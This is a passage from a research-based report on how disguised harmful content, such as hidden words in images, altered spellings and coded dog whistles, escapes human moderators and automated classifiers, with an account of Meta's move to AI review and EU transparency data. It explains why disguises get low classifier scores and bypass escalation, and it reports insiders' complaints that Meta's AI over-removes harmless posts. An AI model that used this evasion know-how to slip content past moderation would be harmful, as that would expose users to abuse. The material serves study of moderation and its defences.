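By contrast, putting three worked examples in the instructions barely changed how many hidden words other models could read. The fine-tuned models also had an easier task than a platform's software would, because their test pictures were made the same way as their training examples. The dataset had no harmless posts, so the fine-tuned models may have improved at judging harm partly because they became more likely to call everything harmful. That is a less likely explanation for their improvement in reading the hidden words.

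The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem. İncidelen and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on their pictures of harmless phrases. At full size, no model read more than 1% of the shaded phrases, even with instructions that described the two layers of text and how to separate them. In thumbnails, where the outlines were gone, the same models read 94% to 100%. The study tested only one style of lettering, so we can't tell from it how the models would do with words hidden in scenes.

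### Hateful illusions that experts missed

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to hide each of 62 hateful messages in each of 30 ordinary scenes, which made 1,860 pictures. The messages were 23 slurs or hateful phrases and 39 images of hate symbols.

Three expert annotators from the research team judged each picture independently, and the majority judgment counted. In the first round, they looked at the original and said whether they could immediately see any message from the set. If most of them could not, they looked at blurred and zoomed-out versions in a second round.

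The annotators saw the message in 1,031 pictures in the first round and in another 540 in the second. The researchers excluded the remaining 289 because they had no complete, recognisable message in any version, which left a final dataset of 1,571 hateful illusions. In the original view, the annotators missed 34% of the readable messages, including 58.9% of slurs and phrases (356 of 604) and 19% of symbols (184 of 967).

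The annotators had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. They knew all 62 possible messages, saw each one in about 30 different pictures, and had good reason to think that almost every picture contained one. The three also agreed well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so we can't blame the misses on one careless annotator.

On the other hand, the researchers asked the annotators in the first round what they could see immediately. Some would presumably have found more messages if they had spent half a minute on each picture or looked at it from farther away. The 34% is the rate at which they missed messages at a glance, and it also depends on how faintly the researchers chose to show the messages, so a platform can't apply it to hidden messages in general.

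The gap between words and symbols may arise because a symbol is a single shape that people may already know, while a word requires them to make out several letters in a row. Oliva and colleagues also note that symmetrical coarse shapes are hard to suppress even when the viewer is close. But Qu and colleagues produced the two groups of pictures in slightly different ways, which may explain some of the gap.

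Software did far worse than the annotators. The best of six moderation classifiers flagged 20.9% of the hidden slurs and phrases and 24.5% of the hidden symbols. The best of nine vision-language models reached 10.2% and 9.0%.

Even these low figures overstate how well the two models detect hidden hateful content. The same classifier flagged 17% of harmless pictures with digits hidden in them, and the same vision-language model flagged 9%. Both were therefore only slightly more likely to flag a hateful picture than a harmless one, if at all. Qu and colleagues describe false positive rates as consistently low across the models, which is fair for most of them but overlooks how little the two best scores show about detecting hateful content.

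The vision-language models' main problem was seeing the messages, not recognising them as hateful. Google's two Gemini models flagged 87% to 90% of the same messages when nothing hid them. GPT-4o flagged all of them, but that was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had used it to choose the messages. None of the models was right more than 9.5% of the time when asked to identify a hidden digit. Some of the classifiers also missed most of the hateful messages that were in plain view, so their failures had a different cause.

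Qu and colleagues traced the problem to the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers. A widely used version of this component gave pictures of the same scene similar numbers, whatever message they contained. Blurring the pictures and adjusting their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%, which fits the idea that fine detail had been hiding the coarse message. Others, including Chen and Soydaner (2026) in *Now You See the Hate*, have since worked on detectors for such pictures.

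### Why one study makes detection look easy

| Test | Viewers | What they knew | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, without a warning | 114 people | Nothing about hidden words | Judged whether six posts were harmful | 64% to 89% right |
| Li and colleagues, with instructions to search | 4 people | Pictures contained hidden words | Inspected 300 posts each | 96% to 98% of words found |
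| Qu and colleagues, original pictures | 3 researchers | All 62 possible messages | Reported what they could see immediately | 66% of readable messages seen |

Differences in what viewers knew can't explain the whole difference in results, since the annotators in the bottom row knew the most and still missed a third of the messages. The choice of pictures probably matters more. Li and colleagues removed pictures whose hidden words people couldn't read, while Qu and colleagues kept pictures whose messages appeared only after blurring or zooming out. If Qu and colleagues had kept only those with a message visible in the original, they would have excluded the 540 difficult pictures, and their annotators would have had a perfect score by definition.

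The tasks also favored the four searchers. Their 96% to 98% comes from carefully inspecting each picture for words that someone had already confirmed were readable, with an unfinished sentence to show that a word was missing. The annotators were experts, but their 66% comes from reporting what they saw at a glance, without such a sentence, in pictures that nobody had screened that way.

A moderator who opens a reported picture is probably most like the 114 people, because the moderator has to decide whether the post is harmful and nobody has mentioned a hidden word. Those participants got between 11% and 36% of their answers wrong, even though they had the helpful sentence and saw no harmless posts. A user who writes "look at the hedges" in the report gives the moderator the advantage that the four searchers had. Without that hint, a moderator might still find the word if the instructions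 for reviewers included looking at the thumbnail.

Neither study compared warned and unwarned viewers on the same task, and neither did the text surveys by Yang and colleagues. Those surveys did include harmless passages, but neither study of harmful pictures measured people's false positives, so we can't tell from them how many harmless photographs a forewarned moderator would remove.

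## When do people miss disguised content?

Moderators who know that pictures can hide words may still miss them because they are rare, and people miss many more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Other disguised posts get through because the moderator doesn't know the code, or because the job encourages quick decisions based on obvious signs.

### Rare targets

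Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of the day looking at harmless luggage and healthy tissue. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, and reported that they were disturbingly inaccurate when the tools were rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment with X-ray images of bags. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% did.

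Professionals also miss rare targets. According to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011), radiologists missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common and 30% in clinical work, where they are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that trained screeners missed rare targets too, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013).

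Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the idea that rarity makes people readier to decide that a bag is safe, rather than worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter on average. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects didn't reliably change.

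Caruso and colleagues outline a leading theory in which people also have a threshold for giving up the search. On the gardening forum, a moderator who sees "turn1p" every hour will recognise it at once, but one who sees it twice a year may take it for a typing mistake or approve the post before reaching it. Rarity therefore mainly affects noticing, the second of the four steps in human detection.

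People may also miss disguised content because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Whichever explanation is right, these people could have seen the target, so a test of whether people can recognise a disguise when they look for it won't predict how often they miss it.

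The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data, and few of the included comparisons tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a test using a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. People apparently adjust to how often each kind of target appears, as well as to how often they find anything at all. A moderator who regularly removes plainly written insults could therefore still miss rarer,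 disguised content.

Rarity doesn't always make people miss more. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses, even among novices, and suggests the task may have been too easy. If so, rarity should increase misses less for "turn1p" than for a word that is barely visible in a photograph.

### How closely moderation resembles these searches

In most of these experiments, people scanned a picture for a known object, whereas a moderator applies a set of rules to one post after another. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells, one at a time, as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

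Platforms often deal with individual mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Epping and colleagues tried this with groups of seven, and the miss rate went up. Majority voting helps only if each person is right more often than not. If three people each have a 48.9% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will spot it 48.4% of the time. Larger groups do worse. Meta has two people label a sample and a third break ties, which would also fail to catch a disguise that most labellers miss.

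Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete to label medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Participants who gave yes-or-no answers, and who got feedback on a set of images that was also 20% cancerous, missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous images. They had no time limit, so a deadline can't explain the misses.

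There is less evidence about rare targets in text. *Hacking The Human* used an email task to examine whether an attacker could exploit the effect. It describes accuracy as falling logarithmically as targets become rarer, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

Differences in feedback are one reason not to apply laboratory figures directly to moderators. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "nothing there" when people learned after every answer whether they were right, presumably because being right many times in a row led them to expect nothing. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and stretch a category to include milder cases as the clear ones become rare. Moderators who get periodic quality checks instead of a verdict on every post might therefore show a weaker effect. But the students who missed half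 the cancerous cells got no feedback during the main task. The researchers had told them how rare the cells were, which may have been enough to produce the effect.

The mix of posts is different too. Reviewers mostly see posts that software or users have flagged, so harmful posts should be much more common in the queue than on the platform. That should help reviewers catch ordinary violations. It helps less with disguised posts, because software rarely flags them, and it doesn't help bystanders, who see the platform's normal mix. Moderators probably miss more disguised posts when such posts are rare, but we can't estimate how many more from the experiments.

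### The cost of being suspicious

Moderators could catch more disguised posts by treating every odd spelling as suspicious, but they would also flag many harmless posts. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful and disguised. At the rates that Yang and colleagues measured, a person reading them all would recognise 92% of the harmful posts and wrongly flag 2.74% of the harmless ones. That would produce 92 correct flags and about 2,737 false ones, so about 3% of the flags would be right.

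| Harmful posts among 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 2,737 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 2,713 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 9,200 | 2,466 | 79% |

The number of harmful posts in each row is an assumption. The two rates come from different surveys with different participants, and the 92% applies only to the most recognisable presentation. But a lower recognition rate would barely change the first row, because false flags far outnumber correct ones. Perfect recognition would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 3.5%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 6.3%.

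The rates would probably also change in practice. A moderator who learns that 97 of every 100 flags were wrong has good reason to require stronger evidence before flagging. That would reduce false alarms and increase misses, the shift Caruso and colleagues found when targets are rare.

### Readers who don't know the code

Coded language makes people fail at the third step, understanding. Someone who sees "turn1p" can at least tell that a character is out of place, but "the purple one" looks like an ordinary phrase, so a moderator who doesn't know the code has no reason to look it up.

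In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) measured how well the general public understands dog whistles, expressions that seem innocent to most people but carry a hostile meaning for a particular group. One of their examples is "soy", which usually refers to a bean but is also used by some people to mock men as weak. The researchers recruited 62 crowd workers to judge 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle.

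Workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 66.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy fell to 49.0% when they had to pick out the expression and 47.3% when they had to choose its meaning, even though they were selecting from a list. They knew they were looking for dog whistles and had no trouble reading the words.

Experience seems to make a big difference. Two members of the research team who knew the subject had labelled the examples separately and discarded fewer than five because of disagreements. Their task was easier in one respect, because the dog whistles came from an existing glossary.

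Four language models were more accurate than the crowd workers at all three tasks. With a few worked examples, the best of them reached 86.7% accuracy at detecting whether a dog whistle was present and 73.5% at identifying its meaning. Software may therefore recognize a coded phrase that a human reader doesn't know, which is the reverse of the usual problem with disguised content. This advantage may not extend to new codes. The models could have learned the glossary's terms from public writing about them, but nobody outside the forum has written about "the purple one".

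Outsiders find it hard to keep up with coded terms. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) explains that its glossary was compiled by outsiders to nearly all the groups whose terms it records. Members of those groups have little reason to help, because explaining a term makes it less useful for covert communication. Groups also abandon terms once outsiders recognise them, so a moderator's list is likely to be out of date. The paper adds that people may repeat a dog whistle without realising what it means, so wide circulation doesn't prove that readers understand it.

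The need to stay readable also limits codes. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that heavier substitution made terms harder to both detect and understand, but it tested language models and left tests with human readers for future work.

Moderators who work in a second language or cover another country's politics presumably have more trouble with codes. They may know the dictionary meaning of every word but miss a reference that local teenagers understand immediately. None of these studies compared local readers with moderators from elsewhere, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

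### Readers who understand but disagree

People who understand a message can still disagree about whether it is harmful, which is a failure at the fourth step, judging. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate social media comments, with five people rating each one. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. The researchers deliberately included more comments that people tend to dispute, so disagreement would be less common in a random sample.

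Ratings varied with personal experience. Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, but 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being targeted. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people in the second group may have become desensitised. The same could happen to moderators, who see others being targeted every working day, although a survey can't establish that exposure caused the difference.

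Belonging to a targeted group doesn't always make people stricter. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), LGBTQ raters labelled slightly fewer comments as toxic than a control group did. A moderator's background can evidently affect their judgments, but a platform can't predict from group membership alone whether they will be stricter or more lenient.

Both studies asked for raters' own opinions about toxicity. Moderators have written policies to apply, which should settle some of these disagreements.

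### Shortcuts and speed

People who label many comments may stop reading them closely. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) suggests that some raters look for trigger words, such as curse words, and may pass abusive comments that contain none. This habit saves time and works well on openly obscene comments, but it works poorly on disguised ones because the disguise alters the word the rater is looking for. A rater working this way has much the same weakness as a keyword filter and fails at the noticing step.

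Careful decisions take longer. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) showed 1,854 US adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to break a policy. The median decision took 11.2 seconds, or less than six seconds per post. People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one.

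Davidson's participants had to choose one post from each pair, and some of their slowest decisions involved two posts with no offensive terms. Without an obvious difference to rely on, they had to consider the topic, the author and other details. A disguised post can look like one of these harmless posts until the reader works out the message. The participants had a reason to keep looking because they had to choose, but a moderator who sees nothing wrong can approve the post.

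These participants judged only 15 pairs each, and none had to meet a moderator's quota, so the 11.2 seconds is a rough guide to how long an attentive person needs, not an estimate of how long moderators take. If a platform allowed less time than that, moderators might fail even to read heavily altered text, since earlier experiments found that some alterations at least doubled reading time.

Tools that save moderators time can also direct their attention away from disguised content. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes software that finds the part of a video most likely to break the rules, so that a reviewer doesn't have to watch all of it. If a ten-minute gardening video shows a banned word for two seconds and the software misses it, the reviewer may watch a different part.

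### Distress, and replacing the target with a hobbit

Moderators have to read hateful material for hours, and some become ill. Jafari and Allan, in *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, cite a Guardian report that more than 140 Facebook moderators had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. They tested whether hateful posts would be less upsetting if a language model replaced the people under attack with fictional characters. In their harmless example, "bakers always ruin the best recipes when making breads" becomes a complaint about hobbits and lembas, the elves' bread in Tolkien's novels.

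The participants were 25 university students, not professional moderators. All were women, Muslims or members of the LGBTQ community, and some belonged to more than one of these groups. Each student judged 40 posts, half about their own community and half about others. Half of the posts in each set had fictional targets.

| Measure | Original posts | Fictional targets |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, posts about their own community (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
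| Distress, posts about other communities (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy, all posts | 83% | 72% |

Substituting fictional groups for real ones reduced distress but made people less accurate. This is plausible because whether a remark is hateful often depends on its target. A reader who sees hobbits insulted has to work out what sort of real group they stand for, much as an outsider has to decipher a code.

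The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, however, because 80% of the posts were hateful. Someone who called every post harmful would have scored 80%, three points below the students' score on the original posts and eight points above their score on the posts with fictional targets. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the students missed more hateful posts after substitution or flagged more harmless ones. The study didn't test how well people detect hateful posts when they are rare.

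Jafari and Allan report that students did best on posts about their own community. With the original wording, the averages imply accuracy of roughly 84% on those posts and 82% on posts about other communities, a gap too small to mean much with 25 students. The gap was wider after substitution, when accuracy on posts about other communities fell to 69%. Jafari and Allan conclude that substitution affected accuracy less for posts about other communities, because the drop was not statistically significant. But this 13-point drop was larger than the drop for posts about the students' own communities, so the lack of significance is more likely due to a small and variable sample.

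The study also offers some evidence about repeated exposure. Among the 12 students who completed all the distress ratings, distress was typically two points higher on a ten-point scale after a session of ten original posts than before they began, and one point higher after a session with fictional targets. Jafari and Allan didn't report whether accuracy fell as distress rose, and 40 posts are far fewer than a moderator would see in a full shift.

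Rewriting posts might have benefits besides reducing distress. *HateBuffer* (2025), which also modifies hateful text to protect moderators, suggests that the changes can slow people down and encourage more thoughtful decisions. But a moderator may need the exact words to spot coded language. If software changed "the purple one" to "the wizard", even someone who knew the forum's code would no longer recognise it.

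## Does disguised content reach a human moderator?

Disguised posts probably reach human moderators much less often than plain ones, because platforms largely use software to decide what moderators see, and a good disguise misleads that software. Even a skilled, alert moderator can't remove a post that the platform doesn't show them. A user's report or a random check can still bring the post to a person, but both are unreliable, and at Meta, AI now does much of the reviewing that people used to do.

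### Why software escalates the wrong posts

Suppose the gardening forum's classifier scores each post from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break the turnip rule. The forum deletes posts that score above 95, sends those between 40 and 95 to a moderator and leaves the rest alone. A post that says "turnip" scores 99 and is deleted. A post about "neeps", a Scots word for turnips, scores 60, and the moderator has to decide whether the rule covers it. A post that says "turn1p" scores 2, so it stays up without going to a moderator.

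This is escalation by uncertainty, which uses a busy moderator's time well as long as the software makes most of its mistakes on posts with middling scores. A successful disguise instead gives a harmful post a very low score. The score of 2 for "turn1p" looks the same as the score of a real post about compost.

Making the scores more accurate on average wouldn't necessarily help. If 50,000 posts score 2, meaning a 2% chance of breaking the rule, and 1,000 of them do break it, the scores are exactly right for the group. But if all 1,000 are disguised, the software has scored every one of them far too low, and a moderator would have to read all 50,000 posts to find them.

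Moderators see some disguised posts. A clumsily disguised one might score 50 and go into the queue. Moderators therefore mostly see the least effective disguises, so a platform that judged its moderators by their success with those posts would overestimate how much disguised content they catch.

### Reports from users

If "turn1p" gets past the software, another member can still report it. Meta's high detection rates don't show that such reports are unnecessary, because the rates leave out the content Meta missed. In *How technology detects violations* (2023), Meta says that for most types of violation, its technology found more than 90% of the content the company acted on before anyone reported it. Meta still calculates its "proactive rate" for hateful conduct as a share of the content it acted on. If software removes 45 of 100 harmful posts, users' reports lead to the removal of 5 more,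 and the other 50 stay up in disguise, the proactive rate is 90%.

Reports also take time to arrive. Suppose 80% of viewers recognise the message, the average Yang and colleagues found among people looking for one, and 1% of those who recognise it report it. Then 8 viewers in 1,000 report the post, and on average the first report comes from the 125th viewer. There is a 45% chance that nobody has reported it after 100 views. At 100 views an hour, the rate for one of the posts in Ofcom's illustration, the first report takes about an hour and a quarter, and then the post joins the queue. The 1% is an assumption. Casual readers would probably recognise fewer messages, which would make the wait longer.

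Whether a disguised post gets reported can depend more on who sees it than on how easily they can read it. If a post circulates among people who welcome it, perhaps only one in 10,000 of those who recognise the message would report it. If 80% of viewers recognise it, the first report would take 12,500 viewers on average, which may be more than the group has members. Abuse aimed at a particular person is more likely to be reported because the target may be one of the first to see it. Reports therefore work better against harassment than against drug sales or propaganda shared among sympathisers.

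Data from Europe suggest that few removals begin with a formal complaint. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a public database a record of each decision to restrict content. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Facebook attributed 186,213 of its roughly 184 million actions, or about 0.1%, to notices from ordinary users and organisations, and another 809 to trusted flaggers, which are organisations with expertise in illegal content whose notices platforms must prioritise.

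These notices cover content alleged to be illegal. Reports that a post breaks a platform's own rules may be counted elsewhere, so the true share of removals that began with a user report is probably higher.

Software already resolves some reports without human review. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that better AI would let it handle more reports this way where the work was easy to automate. Platforms can also fail to act on reports of undisguised content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, cites Futurism's own finding that Meta failed to remove AI-generated videos of child abuse even when users reported them directly.

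A user in the EU whose report fails can take the dispute outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about removals and about content left up on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes of all kinds in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026). This gives the user another chance to get the post removed, but only after it has stayed up through a report and the platform's response.

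### Random checks and limited capacity

A platform can also have people check randomly selected posts, whatever score the software gave them. A disguise doesn't reduce a post's chance of being selected, so this method can find posts that the other methods miss.

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, and reviewers check a random 10,000 of those that no software flagged and no user reported. Nearly all posts fall into that group, so each has about a 0.1% chance of being checked (10,000 ÷ 10,000,000). If 1,000 of each day's posts contain disguised harmful messages, reviewers will see an average of one a day, and none on about 37% of days. They may also miss a disguised post that they do see, as people often miss rare targets.

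Each review is quick, but there are millions of posts. At six seconds per post, roughly the pace of the people in Davidson's survey, 10,000 checks take about 17 hours, or one working day for two people. Giving each post a 50% chance of being checked would take 5 million checks, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

Users post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta says its reviewers can't look at them all. If reviewers checked 10,000 of 2 billion daily posts at random, each post would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of being checked. This is volume-limited review, in which there are too many posts for reviewers to see most of them.

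That capacity is shrinking, at least in Europe. According to Social Media Today, Meta reported about 7,700 moderation staff for the EU in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a cut of 23%. In the first half of 2026, Facebook had 264 million active users in the EU and Instagram had 297 million. The two platforms share their moderation staff, so there is roughly one moderator for every 95,000 users, with anyone who uses both platforms counted twice.

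People can also miss violations in the random samples that Meta uses to estimate prevalence. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose after the company trained its labellers to label it more accurately. They had evidently been missing some of it, even though violent images are usually much easier to spot than a disguised word.

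### How often software decides alone

Platforms must record in the EU's database whether they used automation in each moderation decision, but they fill in these records so differently that adding them together would give a misleading count of decisions made without a person. Very large platforms must also publish reports on how well their automated systems perform. The table compares the two sources for the second half of 2025, using figures from Trujillo and colleagues.

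| Platform | Automation according to the EU database | Detection rate according to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% of decisions fully automated | 94% |
| Pinterest | 99% of decisions partly automated | 93% |
| Facebook | No decisions fully automated | 52% |
| Instagram | No decisions fully automated | 73% |
| X | Almost no decisions automated | 99% |

Meta describes extensive automated moderation in its reports to the EU and said in 2023 that most of its removals happened automatically, so the entries for Facebook and Instagram don't mean that a person made every decision. Pinterest also reports far more full automation than its database records suggest. X claims to have made practically all its decisions without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok's 91% is more credible because its database records and its own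 report give similar shares.

Even a perfect version of the database would leave out disguised posts that evade moderation. Platforms have to file a record when they restrict something, so a post that software allows and nobody reports produces no record. TikTok's 91% is the share of decisions to restrict content that software made alone, so it excludes disguised posts that stayed up because no person ever looked at them.

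Facebook's detection rate in the table means that its automated systems missed almost half of the harmful content in whatever sample Meta used. Yet Facebook reported an accuracy of 100.00%, because harmful content was so rare that missing almost half of it barely lowered the overall accuracy.

YouTube reported an even stranger pair of figures, a detection rate of 0.15% for users' content and an accuracy of 98.9%. They are consistent if about 1.1% of the sample broke the rules and the software caught almost none of it. That seems unlikely to be how YouTube moderates videos, so the company may have used an unusual definition.

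These numbers also don't establish that X's software is better than Facebook's, since a platform with an easier sample would score higher. A detection rate, like a prevalence figure, leaves out any disguised content that the labellers missed.

### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act allows software to make the first decision alone. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post to give its reasons and say whether it used automation. A platform may also use automation to decide on a user's notice if it tells the sender that it did so. The firmest requirement for human involvement applies to appeals, which platforms can't leave to software alone.

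A platform's duties to explain, respond and reconsider therefore begin when it restricts a post, receives a notice or receives a complaint. None of these happens when software allows a disguised post and nobody reports it. The Act also rules out a general obligation to monitor what users post, and it doesn't require people to check a minimum number of unflagged posts.

Article 42 of the Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy for each official EU language and to break down their moderation staff by language. This matters because a good average could hide very poor detection in Maltese or Latvian, and a platform might have few moderators who can read disguised content in those languages.

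In the first reports to follow the EU's standard format, Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content.

The staffing figures have problems too. Trujillo and colleagues found that X listed slightly more English-proficient moderators than moderators in total. TikTok labelled 7 of the 24 languages with country codes. Meta's 5,900 EU moderators work out to about 250 per official language, but Meta has good reason to assign far more people to German than to Maltese. A platform can also count someone who reads three languages under all three, so the number listed for a language may exceed the number who mainly work in it.

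### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would move towards AI enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside companies to enforce its rules. Accenture is one of the companies that have supplied it with human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing team had caught.

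Meta thought AI was better suited than people to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, including drug sales and scams. Offenders in those areas also have an obvious reason to disguise what they post.

In June, the Financial Times reported that large language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. It cited four people familiar with the matter, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta aimed to replace more than 90% of human review for some types of content by the end of 2026.

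Accounts of the report disagree about when the first half went. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while the Chinese summary and Ekonomichna Pravda's Ukrainian article, *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, say 2026. All three say the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that this is the purpose.

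A request for human review presumably concerns a post that software or a user has already flagged. If so, the change makes little difference to a disguised post that nobody escalated, since no person would have seen it. It matters more for a disguised post that someone has reported, because a language model may now review it instead of a person. That could improve detection of some coded language, since models identified dog whistles better than crowd workers did. It would probably worsen detection of words hidden in pictures, which people read far better than most of the models tested.

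Meta employees have objected to the change at least twice. In June, The Decoder reported an insider's complaints that the models were still removing harmless posts or quietly limiting their reach, and that such a rapid rollout needed more oversight. In November, employees told The Guardian that the systems handled context poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble reaching someone who could correct a mistake.

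They also described severely reduced teams. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have only two thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports half or a third.

Some outside evidence suggests that it is hard to reach a person. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, had a documented response for only 98 of the 296 cases in which users said they had appealed. It isn't clear whether people or software wrote the responses. These are only the cases that one organisation happened to record, so we can't infer from them how Meta treats appeals in general.

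Almost all these objections are about posts that Meta shouldn't have removed, but the software may still often miss harmful ones. Someone whose post is wrongly removed knows what happened and has a reason to complain, while a disguised post that the software missed may draw no complaints if its readers enjoyed it.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. Its public figures offer some support for this. Instagram's enforcement precision was just above 87% in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta now puts it at around 92%. That increase is evidence against the idea that AI has made wrongful removals much more common, although a global average could hide worse results in some languages.

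A platform can also make fewer mistakes by enforcing its rules less, as Social Media Today has argued about Meta's earlier results. If the 10% increase in violations found held up outside the tests, weaker enforcement would not explain the drop in mistakes. But the figures come from Meta's internal testing, and no independent body has verified them. Infobae notes that the available accounts don't explain the method, define a mistake or list the languages covered.

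Neither percentage is specific to disguised content. Suppose Meta tested people and AI on 1,000 harmful posts, 10 of them disguised. People find 500 of the posts, including 8 of the disguised ones. AI finds 550, which is 10% more, but none of the disguised ones.

The test may not have included any disguised posts. If Meta drew its examples from the human review queue, it would have left out the posts that software had classified as harmless with high confidence. Meta also says it compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a disguised post that both missed would count as agreement.

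Training could create a similar problem. The Decoder reports that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, and those reviewers rarely saw the most effective disguises. Meta also uses AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same disguised posts as the moderation models, the official figures could improve while those posts stay up.

Unlike human reviewers, AI could read every post, which is a major advantage. If Meta used its language models on everything users uploaded, they would check a post containing "turn1p" even if it had no suspicious score and no user had reported it. Whether the post came down would then depend on whether the model could decipher the word.

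## Can automated moderation learn to see what people see?

Software can learn to read many of the disguises that now fool it, which means much of the gap between software and people comes from how engineers built particular systems. In several tests, simple additions or further training recovered most of the lost accuracy. But researchers usually test a fix on the kinds of disguise they designed it for, and they often don't check how many harmless posts it flags.

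### Restoring altered spelling

A platform can correct a post's spelling before running the classifier on it. A program replaces lookalike characters with ordinary letters, closes gaps inside words, removes repeated letters and turns digits back into the letters they resemble. For example, "Turn1p" becomes "turnip", and the classifier treats it like any other use of the word.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added spelling correction to a Polish safety classifier. They altered 520 harmful chatbot requests in six ways and measured the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score, averaged over five categories of harm, was 0.496 on the original requests and 0.405 on the altered ones. Correcting the spelling raised it to 0.473, recovering about three quarters of the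 loss.

Górski and colleagues call this a partly closed loop because they wrote the program to undo alterations they had made themselves, and the classifier had already seen some of the same kinds in training. We therefore can't tell from the result how well the program would perform against someone who notices that "turn1p" no longer works and tries something else.

Correction can also create false positives. A program that closed gaps and replaced digits too aggressively would find the word "turnip" in "turn 1p into £1". Górski and colleagues protect numbers and web addresses from correction, but all 520 requests in their test were harmful, so it couldn't show whether correction damaged harmless text.

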